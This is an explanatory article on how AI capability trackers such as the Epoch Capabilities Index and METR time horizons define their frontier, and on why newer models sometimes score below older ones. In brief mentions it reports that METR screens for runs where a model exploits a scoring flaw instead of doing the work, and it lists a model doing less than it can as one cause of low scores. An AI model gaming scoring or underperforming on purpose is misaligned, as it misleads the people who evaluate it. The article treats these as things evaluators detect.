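# Frontier AI capability trackers when newer models score below older ones

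## What does a frontier capability tracker measure, and how is one built?

A frontier capability tracker is a dated series of scores that shows how well the best artificial intelligence (AI) models do on a test, or on an index that combines many tests. Research groups, companies and governments publish these trackers to follow how fast AI is improving. "Frontier" here means the best measured performance among a stated set of models at a stated time. Most trackers cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of their charts plot scores against release dates.

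Frontier charts mostly rise because developers usually release stronger models than they had before. The summer of 2026 was an exception on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI produces. In Epoch AI's data, accessed on 1 September 2026, the highest score was 162.48, for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. None of the twenty models released after that date matched it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest at 161.59, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06. The same scores can therefore correctly produce a flat line from June onward, if the chart shows the best score so far, or a fall from 162.48 to 161.59, if it shows the best new model of each quarter.

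The plateau did not appear on every index, and it did not last. On the same 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked the new Claude Fable 5.1 first on its index with 66 points, where Opus 5 (63) already scored higher than Fable 5 (62). According to the public dashboard Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best ECI score to 174 by November.

### Benchmark scores and protocols

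A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of marking them. The score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal, and automatic tests check whether each one succeeded. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model attempts each task three times, and the score is the average over all 198 attempts. Other AI models mark long written work, for which no automatic test exists.

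A model's score can change with the testing conditions, so a tracker needs a protocol, a written set of conditions that applies to every model. Artificial Analysis sets the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, to 0 for non-reasoning models. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it uses 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. It caps the length of answers from non-reasoning models and retries up to 30 times when a connection fails. Its Intelligence Index is an average of nine benchmarks with fixed weights, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter.

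Scores on tasks with many steps also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffolds that outside developers had built. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024.

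### From scores to a series

Building a tracker starts with deciding which models are eligible. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model enters the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale, because scores close to either end carry little information. Other trackers cover only the models their staff have had time to test. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete, warns readers not to treat its chart as a full record of the most capable models. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, so none of them could set a record there.

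The next step is to gather scores, ideally all produced under one protocol. Trackers that draw on many sources have to compromise on this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, combines Epoch's own test results, which use consistent setups, with results from outside sources, which generally do not use the same scaffold for every model. Many models also now run at several effort levels, and Artificial Analysis plots only the highest-scoring level for each model.

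Each score then needs a date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used the day the developer first publicly announced the model. The original GPT-3 was no longer available when they ran their tests, so they tested a substitute that OpenAI advertises as equivalent and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. Epoch's September table gives a release date of 25 January 2024 for the version of GPT-4 Turbo labeled November 2023. This discrepancy doesn't affect the frontier, because that model scored 125.98, just below the 126.19 that GPT-4 already had, but a date that is off by two months could move a record from one quarter to another.

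The last choice before plotting is the frontier rule, which turns dated scores into a line. A running maximum gives, for each date, the highest score of any eligible model released so far. A current-period maximum gives the highest score among models released within one period, such as a quarter or a year. Some trackers instead fit a straight line through the record-setting models, those that scored higher than every eligible model released before them. These models are usually labeled "SOTA (state of the art) on release".

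### How the Epoch Capabilities Index turns many benchmarks into one number

A single benchmark rarely works for long as a tracker because it can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near full marks. Ho and colleagues addressed this by "stitching" benchmarks together. If enough AI models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical model can place all the models and tests on one scale. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams.

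The index rests on one equation. For a model with capability C, and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the figures are 59% and 72%. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes clearly between models within a narrow ECI range, but hardly at all outside it.

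The equation also gives a feel for the size of the gap in the opening example. With these slopes, Fable 5 at 162.48 should score about 79.7% on WeirdML and Opus 5 at 161.59 about 78.5%. On ARC-AGI, where both models are far up the flat part of the curve, the expected scores are 97.3% and 96.8%. (This is a rough calculation, as the slopes come from a later fit than the September scores.)

Epoch estimates every C, D and α together from the benchmark results, using a Bayesian method that yields a range of plausible values for each. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range, and Epoch gives a 90% interval alongside it. The method uses only scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so nothing in it forces newer models to come out higher. Because Epoch estimates all the values together, a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for other models.

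The equation does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 162 has meaning only in comparison with other scores. In theory, Epoch AI explains, a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

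Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model does. Several Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than it predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled professionals. It had them attempt most of the tasks in its collection and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than an ordinary average. The 170 tasks in the original study by Kwa and colleagues ranged from picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which takes seconds, to software projects of around 30 hours. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. METR now uses six runs per task,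 and its reviewers check for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Every run counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The equation resembles the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from models' scores, but METR fixes it beforehand from human times. The time horizon is therefore in minutes and hours and needs no reference models.

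Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, this gives a β close to 1, so the odds of success are roughly h divided by t. They are about one to two on a two-hour task and four to one on a 15-minute task, so a model can still fail often on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

The horizon does not measure how long a model can run unattended, and a model does not have even odds on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

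These figures also depend on the protocol. When METR (2026) switched testing software, it ran the same tasks on both systems and measured GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes on the old one and 6.0 on the new. METR concluded that two of the five models it compared, including GPT-4o, did significantly better under the old software. The task collection also limits how long a horizon METR can measure reliably. Only 31 of the current 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Below that limit, the time horizon and the ECI roughly agree. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon.

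### Which rule each tracker uses

Publishers tend to describe their tests in great detail but their frontier rule only briefly, if at all. Besides the trackers already introduced, this section draws on Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a page of live charts, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI).

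| Tracker | What it plots | Frontier rule |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Results on its own tests | Running maximum ("best-so-far") |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Straight line through record-setting models |
| METR | 50% and 80% time horizons | None stated on the chart page |
| Artificial Analysis | Progress Index by release date | Running maximum ("Highest score to date") |
| Artificial Analysis | Progress Index "Over Time" | None stated |
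| Stanford HAI | Benchmark scores relative to a human baseline | Best model of each year |
| Stanford HAI | Ratings from the Arena website | "Top" model, with no rule stated |

Epoch applies its rule to two separate frontiers, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. GPT-4.5 therefore counts as a record-setter among non-reasoning models with 137.63, even though the reasoning model o1 had reached 142.67 two months earlier. Unlike either chart in the opening example, Epoch's fitted line shows neither a plateau nor a fall. It is fitted to 13 reasoning models, ending with Fable 5, and weaker releases after that don't affect it. Epoch extends the line past the last record and marks the extension as lying beyond the fitted range. By 13 August 2026 the extended line had reached 164.48, two points above the highest score any model had achieved.

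METR's chart has one point for each model it measured. Kwa and colleagues fitted the original trend to frontier models that METR had chosen to evaluate, but the rule for including models in the trend may since have become narrower. In the table of growth rates in its January 2026 update, METR counted "SoTA Models" separately (11 out of 14). It also left out some older models, partly because they had been far from the frontier at release. This suggests that METR now fits the trend to models that set a new record, but it did not define "SoTA Models" in the update.

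Stanford HAI's human-baseline chart is the only one of the seven whose wording describes a current-period maximum. Taken literally, its line would drop in any year whose best model did worse than the previous year's. The report does not explain whether an older model can count as the best of a later year, which would prevent the drop. Its charts of Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, are harder to interpret. The editors write that Meta's performance there "has flattened since early 2025" and attribute this to a slowdown in competitive releases. A running maximum, which shows the best score to date, would look flat whether Meta had released nothing new or several weaker models.

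## Why can a running maximum never fall while a current-period maximum can?

A running maximum can't fall because it never drops a model from the comparison, so each quarter's best score is at least as high as the previous quarter's. A current-period maximum can fall because it uses a new group of models each period, and the best of them may score lower than the best of the previous group.

The running maximum of any list of numbers never falls. If someone rolls a die five times and gets 3, 5, 2, 6 and 1, the highest roll so far goes 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, even though the die hasn't changed.

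### Definitions and proof

Divide time into periods of equal length, and take a fixed set of eligible models, each with one score and one release date. The current-period maximum C and the running maximum R are then

C(t) = the highest score among models released in period t

R(t) = the highest score among models released in period t or earlier

The models that count towards R(t) are those that counted towards R(t − 1), plus the new ones from period t. The best score in the combined group is the higher of the two groups' best scores, so

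R(t) = max(R(t − 1), C(t))

The running maximum R(t) is the larger of R(t − 1) and C(t), so it is never lower than R(t − 1). The current-period maximum C(t) can be higher than, lower than or the same as C(t − 1), because the two periods have no models in common.

The proof assumes that the scores and the set of models stay fixed. If a tracker corrects a score or removes a model, it may publish a lower running maximum than it did before. Within one vintage (the whole series as published on one date), the running maximum still can't fall.

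A rising running maximum is therefore no evidence that new models keep getting better. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fits growth curves to the running maximum on five benchmarks and writes that frontier performance on every major benchmark rose "monotonically" (without ever falling) between 2020 and 2025. But a running maximum cannot fall, even when newer models score lower. The useful information in such a chart is how fast the line rises and where it levels off. Krakauer's fitted curve for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, levels off at 94%.

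### The two series on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The table below applies both definitions to Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with Epoch's reasoning and non-reasoning frontiers pooled. The last column shows the gap to record, R(t) − C(t).

| Quarter | Best new model | C | R | Gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | GPT-4 (March version) | 126.19 | 126.19 | 0 |
| 2023 Q2 | GPT-4 (June version) | 121.92 | 126.19 | 4.27 |
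| 2023 Q3 | Claude Instant | 121.07 | 126.19 | 5.12 |
| 2023 Q4 | Claude 2.1 | 118.31 | 126.19 | 7.88 |
| 2024 Q1 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.51 | 126.51 | 0 |
| 2024 Q2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | 130.00 | 0 |
| 2024 Q3 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 136.64 | 0 |
| 2024 Q4 | o1 | 142.67 | 142.67 | 0 |
| 2025 Q1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 144.63 | 144.63 | 0 |
| 2025 Q2 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 147.51 | 0 |
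| 2025 Q3 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | 0 |
| 2025 Q4 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 155.07 | 0 |
| 2026 Q1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 158.55 | 0 |
| 2026 Q2 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 162.48 | 0 |
| 2026 Q3 (to 1 September) | Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 162.48 | 0.89 |

The two series are identical for the ten quarters from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, because a model set a new record in each one. They differ in only four quarters. The current-period maximum fell three times during 2023, by 7.88 points in total, while the running maximum stayed at 126.19. The current-period maximum fell again in the third quarter of 2026, but by much less, and the 90% intervals of the two models involved overlap almost completely.

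### What each series leaves out

Readers can calculate the R column from the C column, since R(t) is the largest of C(1) through C(t), but they can't fully recover C from R. When R rises, its new value must come from the current period, so C(t) equals R(t). When R is flat, C(t) could be any score no higher than R(t). The flat line through 2023 would look the same if the best new model of the fourth quarter had scored 126 or 60 instead of 118.31.

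A tracker that publishes only the running maximum hides every decline in the current-period maximum. If the current-period maximum C(t) is below C(t − 1), it is also below the running maximum R(t − 1), so R doesn't change. But a flat R doesn't prove that C declined. In January 2024 the best new model scored 125.98, up from 118.04 in December, while the running maximum stayed at 126.19.

If a tracker publishes the gap to record next to R, readers can subtract the gap from R to recover C. The gap can differ from the latest decline. In the fourth quarter of 2023, C fell by 2.76 points from the quarter before, but the gap was 7.88 because the best scores in the two preceding quarters were already below GPT-4's.

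The current-period maximum can also miss regressions, because it keeps only one model per period. Google DeepMind's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 143.04, below the March version's 144.63. The quarterly series does not show this drop; it rose to 147.51 that quarter because of o3-pro.

### Periods without releases

No model in Epoch's table has a release date in October 2023, so that month has no highest score and monthly C is undefined. The chart should have a break there.

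October had no model release, so it is better left blank than filled with a zero or with September's score of 112.62. A zero would show a collapse in October and a full recovery to 118.31 in November, and zero has no special meaning on the ECI's scale. Repeating September's score would imply that a model with that score was released in October. It would also mix the two measures, because old models would count in some months and not in others.

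The running maximum needs no separate decision about periods without new models. Such a period adds nothing to the comparison, so R(t) equals R(t − 1). The formula gives the same result under the mathematical convention that the maximum of an empty set is minus infinity. R is undefined only before the first eligible release.

### How the width of the window changes the picture

The number of declines in the same set of scores depends heavily on the length of the period. The counts below cover all of Epoch's table, from February 2023 to August 2026, and leave out the two monthly comparisons that involve October 2023.

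| Length of period | Comparisons | Declines in C | Largest decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 40 | 16 | 31.86 |
| Quarter | 14 | 4 | 4.27 |
| Half-year | 7 | 2 | 5.12 |
| Year | 3 | 0 | none |

With annual periods, C is 126.19 in 2023, 142.67 in 2024, 155.07 in 2025 and 162.48 in 2026 so far. The long dip in 2023 and the small one in 2026 both disappear because each followed a record set in the same calendar year.

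Monthly periods show the opposite extreme, because most months don't include a serious attempt at the record. From April to August 2026, C goes 161.71, 157.73, 162.48, 161.59, 157.12, falling in three of four steps while the running maximum rose over the same stretch. The largest monthly decline, almost 32 points, came in April 2023, the month after GPT-4. The only releases in the table that month were four small models, the best of which scored 94.33, so the decline reflects only the release calendar.

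Longer periods usually produce fewer declines, but not always smaller ones. The largest half-yearly decline is bigger than the largest quarterly one because the half-yearly series goes directly from GPT-4 to the best model of the following six months, while the quarterly series splits that drop into two steps.

A rolling maximum makes the width of the window adjustable without tying it to the calendar. Over the last w months it is

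W(t) = max(C(t − w + 1), …, C(t))

leaving out any month without a release. With w = 1 this is the monthly current-period maximum. Each increase in w adds older models to the comparison, so the value for a given month can only stay the same or go up, and once the window reaches back to the first month in the data it is the running maximum. For August 2026, a one-month window gives 157.12 (Gemini 3.7 Flash), a two-month window gives 161.59 (Claude Opus 5), and any window of three months or more gives 162.48 (Claude Fable 5).

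A rolling maximum falls only when its best model drops out of the window before another has matched it. The window width needed to prevent this depends on the longest wait for a new record. On the ECI, that wait was 352 days, from GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. With a ten-month window, GPT-4 drops out in January 2024 and the maximum falls by 0.21 points. With an eleven-month window, the maximum never falls in the table, so it matches the running maximum on these data.

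The two measures are thus opposite ends of a range of window widths, and choosing a width in between means judging how long an old model should count. A one-year window would have made no difference so far, but it would let the line fall if a record stood for more than a year.

### How dates and period boundaries create or remove declines

The 2026 decline also depends on where the quarters begin. Fable 5 came out three weeks before the end of the second quarter. If quarters started in December, March, June and September instead, Fable 5 and Opus 5 would fall in the same quarter, and C would not decline. Its last three values would be 156.22, 161.71 and 162.48. The 2023 dip deserves more weight because it still appears with these quarters. C falls from 126.19 to 121.92 and then 118.31 before recovering to 126.51.

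A single release date can matter just as much. Epoch dates the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, the last day of the quarter. If it had been dated one day later, the best new model of the first quarter would have been Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.80, and C would have fallen 0.87 points from the previous quarter's 142.67, almost exactly the size of the 2026 decline.

Epoch's table dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024, which has a larger effect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of AI prices, places the model in November 2023. Epoch's table is also inconsistent, since it dates the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 6 November 2023. Moving GPT-4 Turbo to November would raise C for the fourth quarter of 2023 from 118.31 to 125.98. This would turn the quarter's decline of 2.76 points into a rise of 4.91 and shrink the gap to record from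 7.88 points to 0.21. The deepest part of the 2023 dip is therefore largely due to how the table dates one model.

None of this affects the running maximum, R, much. GPT-4 Turbo never held the record, and a one-day delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have moved one increase in R back by a day. A wrong date can change when R rises, but it can't make R fall.

A related problem is that the current period isn't over. Until it ends, C can only rise as developers release more models, so an early reading is biased towards showing a decline. Epoch's September data was collected with a month of the third quarter left, and the newest model in it dates from 13 August. Artificial Analysis was already ranking Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so that model almost certainly belongs to the third quarter too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch later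 scored it at 164, against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had 161.06 in the September table, so the scores had shifted, and Fable 5.1's 164 isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 162.48. Still, Fable 5.1's lead over Sol suggests that the completed quarter may show no decline.

### Contemporaneous and sequential frontiers in economics

Economists who study productivity faced this choice long before anyone tracked AI models. A production frontier is the most output firms can get from given inputs, such as the most chicken meat from a set amount of labor, machinery and materials. Data envelopment analysis (DEA), a common method, estimates the frontier from the best performers in the data, without assuming a formula for how inputs become output. A researcher with data from several years has to decide which years' performers to include.

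*Non-parametric efficiency, progress and regress measures for panel data* (Tulkens and Vanden Eeckaut, 1995) sets out three kinds of frontier and compares them with a fourth approach, window analysis. Each has a counterpart among AI trackers.

| Frontier in economics | Observations it uses | Nearest equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous | One period only | Current-period maximum |
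| Sequential | All periods up to the present one | Running maximum |
| Intertemporal | All periods in the data, including later ones | Highest score in the whole table |
| Window | Neighboring periods | Rolling maximum |

The intertemporal frontier is useful for comparing models but not for tracking progress. On the ECI it would be 162.48 at every date, 36.29 points above GPT-4's score even on the day GPT-4 was released. Window analysis doesn't exactly match the rolling maximum either. *Technical Change vs Efficiency Change* (Bontemps, Nauges and colleagues) describes a version whose window extends equally far into the past and the future.

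In *A Sequential Malmquist-Luenberger Productivity Index*, Oh and Heshmati (2009) define the sequential frontier like a running maximum, by combining each period's set of production possibilities with all earlier sets. They also prove that the sequential and contemporaneous methods give the same productivity index if each period's set contains the one before. The ten quarters of unbroken ECI records are the one-dimensional case of this result.

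Oh and Heshmati's argument for the sequential frontier builds on work by the economist V. Shestalova. Technology as a whole rarely gets worse, because people don't forget how to make things. If a contemporaneous frontier shows a developed economy's technology getting worse, the decline probably comes from the method, and Oh and Heshmati call it "spurious technical regress". They accept Shestalova's exception for industries such as mining, where technical regress is not unusual.

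The choice affects both whether economists report a decline and how they explain growth. Productivity indexes usually separate movements of the frontier from "efficiency change", which is how far producers catch up with the frontier or fall behind it. Oh and Heshmati applied both methods to 26 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1970 to 2003. Total productivity developed similarly under the two methods, but its components differed considerably. A sequential frontier cannot move inward, so a fall in performance has to appear as producers falling behind it. In an AI chart, the same fall appears as a flat record and a growing gap between that record and current scores.

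Earlier studies of agriculture had found rapid technical regress in most developing countries. Nin-Pratt, Arndt and Preckel (2003), in *Is agricultural productivity in developing countries really shrinking?*, argued that this finding came partly from how those studies defined technology. Using a different definition, they found that productivity was growing in most of the countries in their sample, mainly because of technical progress.

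But sometimes the frontier moves inward, and a sequential method will miss it. Bontemps, Nauges and colleagues (2012), in *Food Safety Regulation and Firm Productivity*, studied French poultry processors from 1996 to 2006, a period in which the European Union tightened its food safety rules. They grant that "what was possible yesterday should be possible today", but add that some of what was authorized yesterday no longer is. They also note that a firm that uses the same inputs to produce slightly less but much safer meat looks less productive if the statistics count only the quantity of meat.

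To detect such periods, Bontemps and colleagues paired the sequential frontier with a second one that pools the observations from a given year onward. The sequential frontier's set of possibilities grows when there is progress, and the second frontier's set shrinks when there is regress. They found progress in the chicken industry until 2002 and apparent regress from 2003 to 2006.

For the ECI, the backward series would be the highest score among models released in a given quarter or later. It is 162.48 for every quarter through the second quarter of 2026 and 161.59 for the third. It therefore shows the 2026 decline but not the 2023 one, because later models have since scored higher than GPT-4. A backward series shows only declines from which the frontier has not yet recovered, so it can't replace the current-period maximum as a record of past declines.

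### How far the economic argument applies to AI models

The case for a sequential frontier is in one respect stronger for AI than for manufacturing, because a trained model is a computer file, which doesn't wear out like a machine or run out like ore. Once a developer has built a model that scores 162.48, that score remains possible even if the next quarter's release is weaker. The running maximum is therefore the right measure of the best score any model has achieved, and it would make no sense for it to fall.

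The current-period maximum instead measures how good the models that developers are releasing now are. The economists' reason for calling declines spurious doesn't apply to it, because it isn't meant to measure what is technologically possible. The 2023 figures fairly describe a year in which no later release in Epoch's table matched GPT-4, even if the exact depth of the dip depends on a date.

The contemporaneous frontier is also only a loose match for the current-period maximum. Bontemps and colleagues include every firm operating in a given year, so last year's leader counts again if it is still in business, and the frontier falls only if the leading firms decline or disappear. The current-period maximum includes only new releases, so it can fall without any existing model getting worse or leaving the market. The closer equivalent in AI is the available-model maximum, the best score among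 all models that people can use at the time, regardless of release date. By that measure, Fable 5 would still count in the third quarter of 2026, as long as people could still use it.

A more basic problem is that the sequential method assumes progress, which some readers of AI trackers want to test. *Technical Change vs Efficiency Change* lists this "implicit assumption of technical progress" as the method's limitation. Economists may be willing to assume that French cheese makers haven't lost technical knowledge, but someone who wants to know whether new AI models are still improving needs a measure that can also show decline.

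The poultry example also applies here, since a capability score counts only one kind of output. A new model that scores slightly lower but costs a tenth as much may be an advance that the ECI can't measure. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) instead defines the frontier as the lowest expected cost of getting a correct answer from any available model or a human expert. This frontier is a minimum, so progress lowers it. It fell exponentially between May 2024 and February 2025, mainly because of reasoning models and cheap, lightweight ones.

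Du applied DEA to AI models, with price as the input and a quality score as the output. Of 318 models on sale in March 2026, only two were on the frontier. Both were from Liquid and priced at one cent per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). By this measure, the frontier didn't move between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Over the same year, the running maximum on the ECI rose by 12.4 points.

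## Why would a newer model score below an older one?

Many newer models score below older ones because they come from a developer that was already behind. Of the twenty models in Epoch AI's September table that came out after Claude Fable 5, fifteen came from companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. None of those companies had set an ECI record since Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. For example, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.15 in August 2026, 6.33 points below Fable 5 but 2.25 above Grok 4.5, which xAI had released five weeks earlier.

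A lower score needs more explanation when the older model comes from the same developer, or when the newer one was expected to lead. Apart from random error, which can lower a score even if the model and the test haven't changed, there are five main causes.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| The new model is a smaller, faster or more specialized product | It scores higher than the previous model of its own class |
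| An update shifted the model's strengths | Some benchmarks rise and others fall under identical conditions |
| The scoring rule penalizes something other than lack of ability | Marking the same answers differently changes which model is ahead |
| The two models ran under different settings | The gap closes when both get the same effort, budget and software |
| The new model does less than it can | The score recovers with a different prompt or without safeguards |

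### Smaller and faster products

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant twelve days later. GPT-5.5 scored 158.67 on the ECI, while Instant scored 143.56, below the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. The two models' 90% intervals are more than 10 points apart, so the difference is too large to be noise. But developers use names like Instant, Flash and mini for models that respond faster or cost less, so a low score for one of these isn't evidence that the developer's best models have got worse.

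The choice of product affects the score even among models released on the same day. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and they scored 161.06 (Sol), 158.86 (Terra) and 156.21 (Luna).

The fairest comparison for a new model is with the previous model of the same class. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 149.33 in March 2026, slightly below the full GPT-5 from the previous August, which scored 150, but 3.42 points above GPT-5 mini. However, names are only a rough guide to class. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on the same day, and Inkling-Small scored higher, at 150.17 against 148.73.

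Whether a newer model counts as a regression also depends on which older model the reader takes as its predecessor. In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored below Fable 5 but 3.86 points above Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the Opus line. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.65 points below GPT-5.5 Pro but 2.39 points above the standard GPT-5.5.

### Updates to the same model

Google DeepMind released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro within about ten weeks. The May version scored lower than the first, but the June version scored higher than both.

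| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 144.63 | 142.62 to 147.29 |
| May 2025 | 143.04 | 139.62 to 145.84 |
| June 2025 | 145.84 | 144.08 to 147.58 |

The March interval contains all three scores, so the dip in May may not be real. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern that spring, rising from 140.84 in April to 142.30 in May, then falling to 140.52 in June.

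If the dip is real, testers can't explain it from the ECI alone. An update that makes a model better at coding and worse at math might raise or lower its overall score only slightly. To detect those changes, testers need scores for both versions on each benchmark, from the same setup.

A newer model may also score lower because it is more specialized. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.52, just below the 151.00 of the general-purpose Kimi K2.6. Its name suggests that Moonshot built it for programming, so a general index may miss most of the improvement.

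Grok 4.3 Beta is a better candidate for a real regression. It came out two months after Grok 4.20 and scored 2.93 points lower, at 149.16 against 152.09. Their intervals overlap by little more than a point. But "Beta" suggests an unfinished version, and Grok 4.5 had passed both by July.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to software developers, on the same questions. One task was to decide whether a number was prime, reasoning step by step. On 500 such questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Its average response shrank from 821 characters to about 4, because the June version usually skipped the reasoning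 and answered "No".

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would get full marks. They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers (products of two primes). The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always that it was composite. Even when the March version listed the possible factors, it didn't carry out the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models in the study, including two versions of GPT-3.5, were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

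When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers in a revised version of the paper, GPT-4's drop was smaller, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mix of primes and composites. The June result therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation well, but the March result is harder to explain as guessing. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of composites, since Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded those with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognize.

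A second math task in the revised paper shows more clearly what changed. The models had to count "happy numbers". A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits.

| GPT-4 version | Without step-by-step prompt | With step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction to reason step by step, the June version did slightly better than the March one. The decline occurred almost entirely because the instruction no longer had much effect.

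Chen and colleagues submitted the models' answers to 50 easy programming problems directly to an automatic judge, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%. The newer model was better at programming, but it originally scored lower because it was worse at following the instruction to return only code.

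Formatting can also make an older model look worse than it is. In a test that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The software running the test couldn't read some of the March version's correct answers because they weren't in the expected format.

Some changes went beyond format. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes but made more new ones. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. The June version scored 4.27 points lower on the ECI, which suggests it was worse, but the intervals overlap.

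### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument was that a model's capability (what it can do) differs from its behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Chatbots acquire their capabilities in pre-training, which is expensive and takes months for the largest models. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, can bring out or suppress those capabilities. Because developers fine-tune often, Narayanan and Kapoor expected behavior to vary a lot between versions and capability to stay mostly the same. This division is less clear today because, after pre-training, developers now put much more effort into training models to reason.

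A benchmark measures a model's behavior, from which testers infer its capability. If a score recovers when the tester changes the prompt or strips out formatting, the model still had the capability. A score that doesn't recover is weaker evidence of a loss, because the tester may not have found the right prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a later talk that it is hard to know whether a test measures "something intrinsic to the model" or an artifact of the prompt.

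Whether a newer model has lost an ability or just needs a different prompt may not matter much to users. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, a company whose software stops working after an update gains little from knowing that a different prompt would fix it. A tracker should therefore try several ways of bringing out a model's ability if it measures what AI can do, but use customers' own prompts and settings if it measures what they get.

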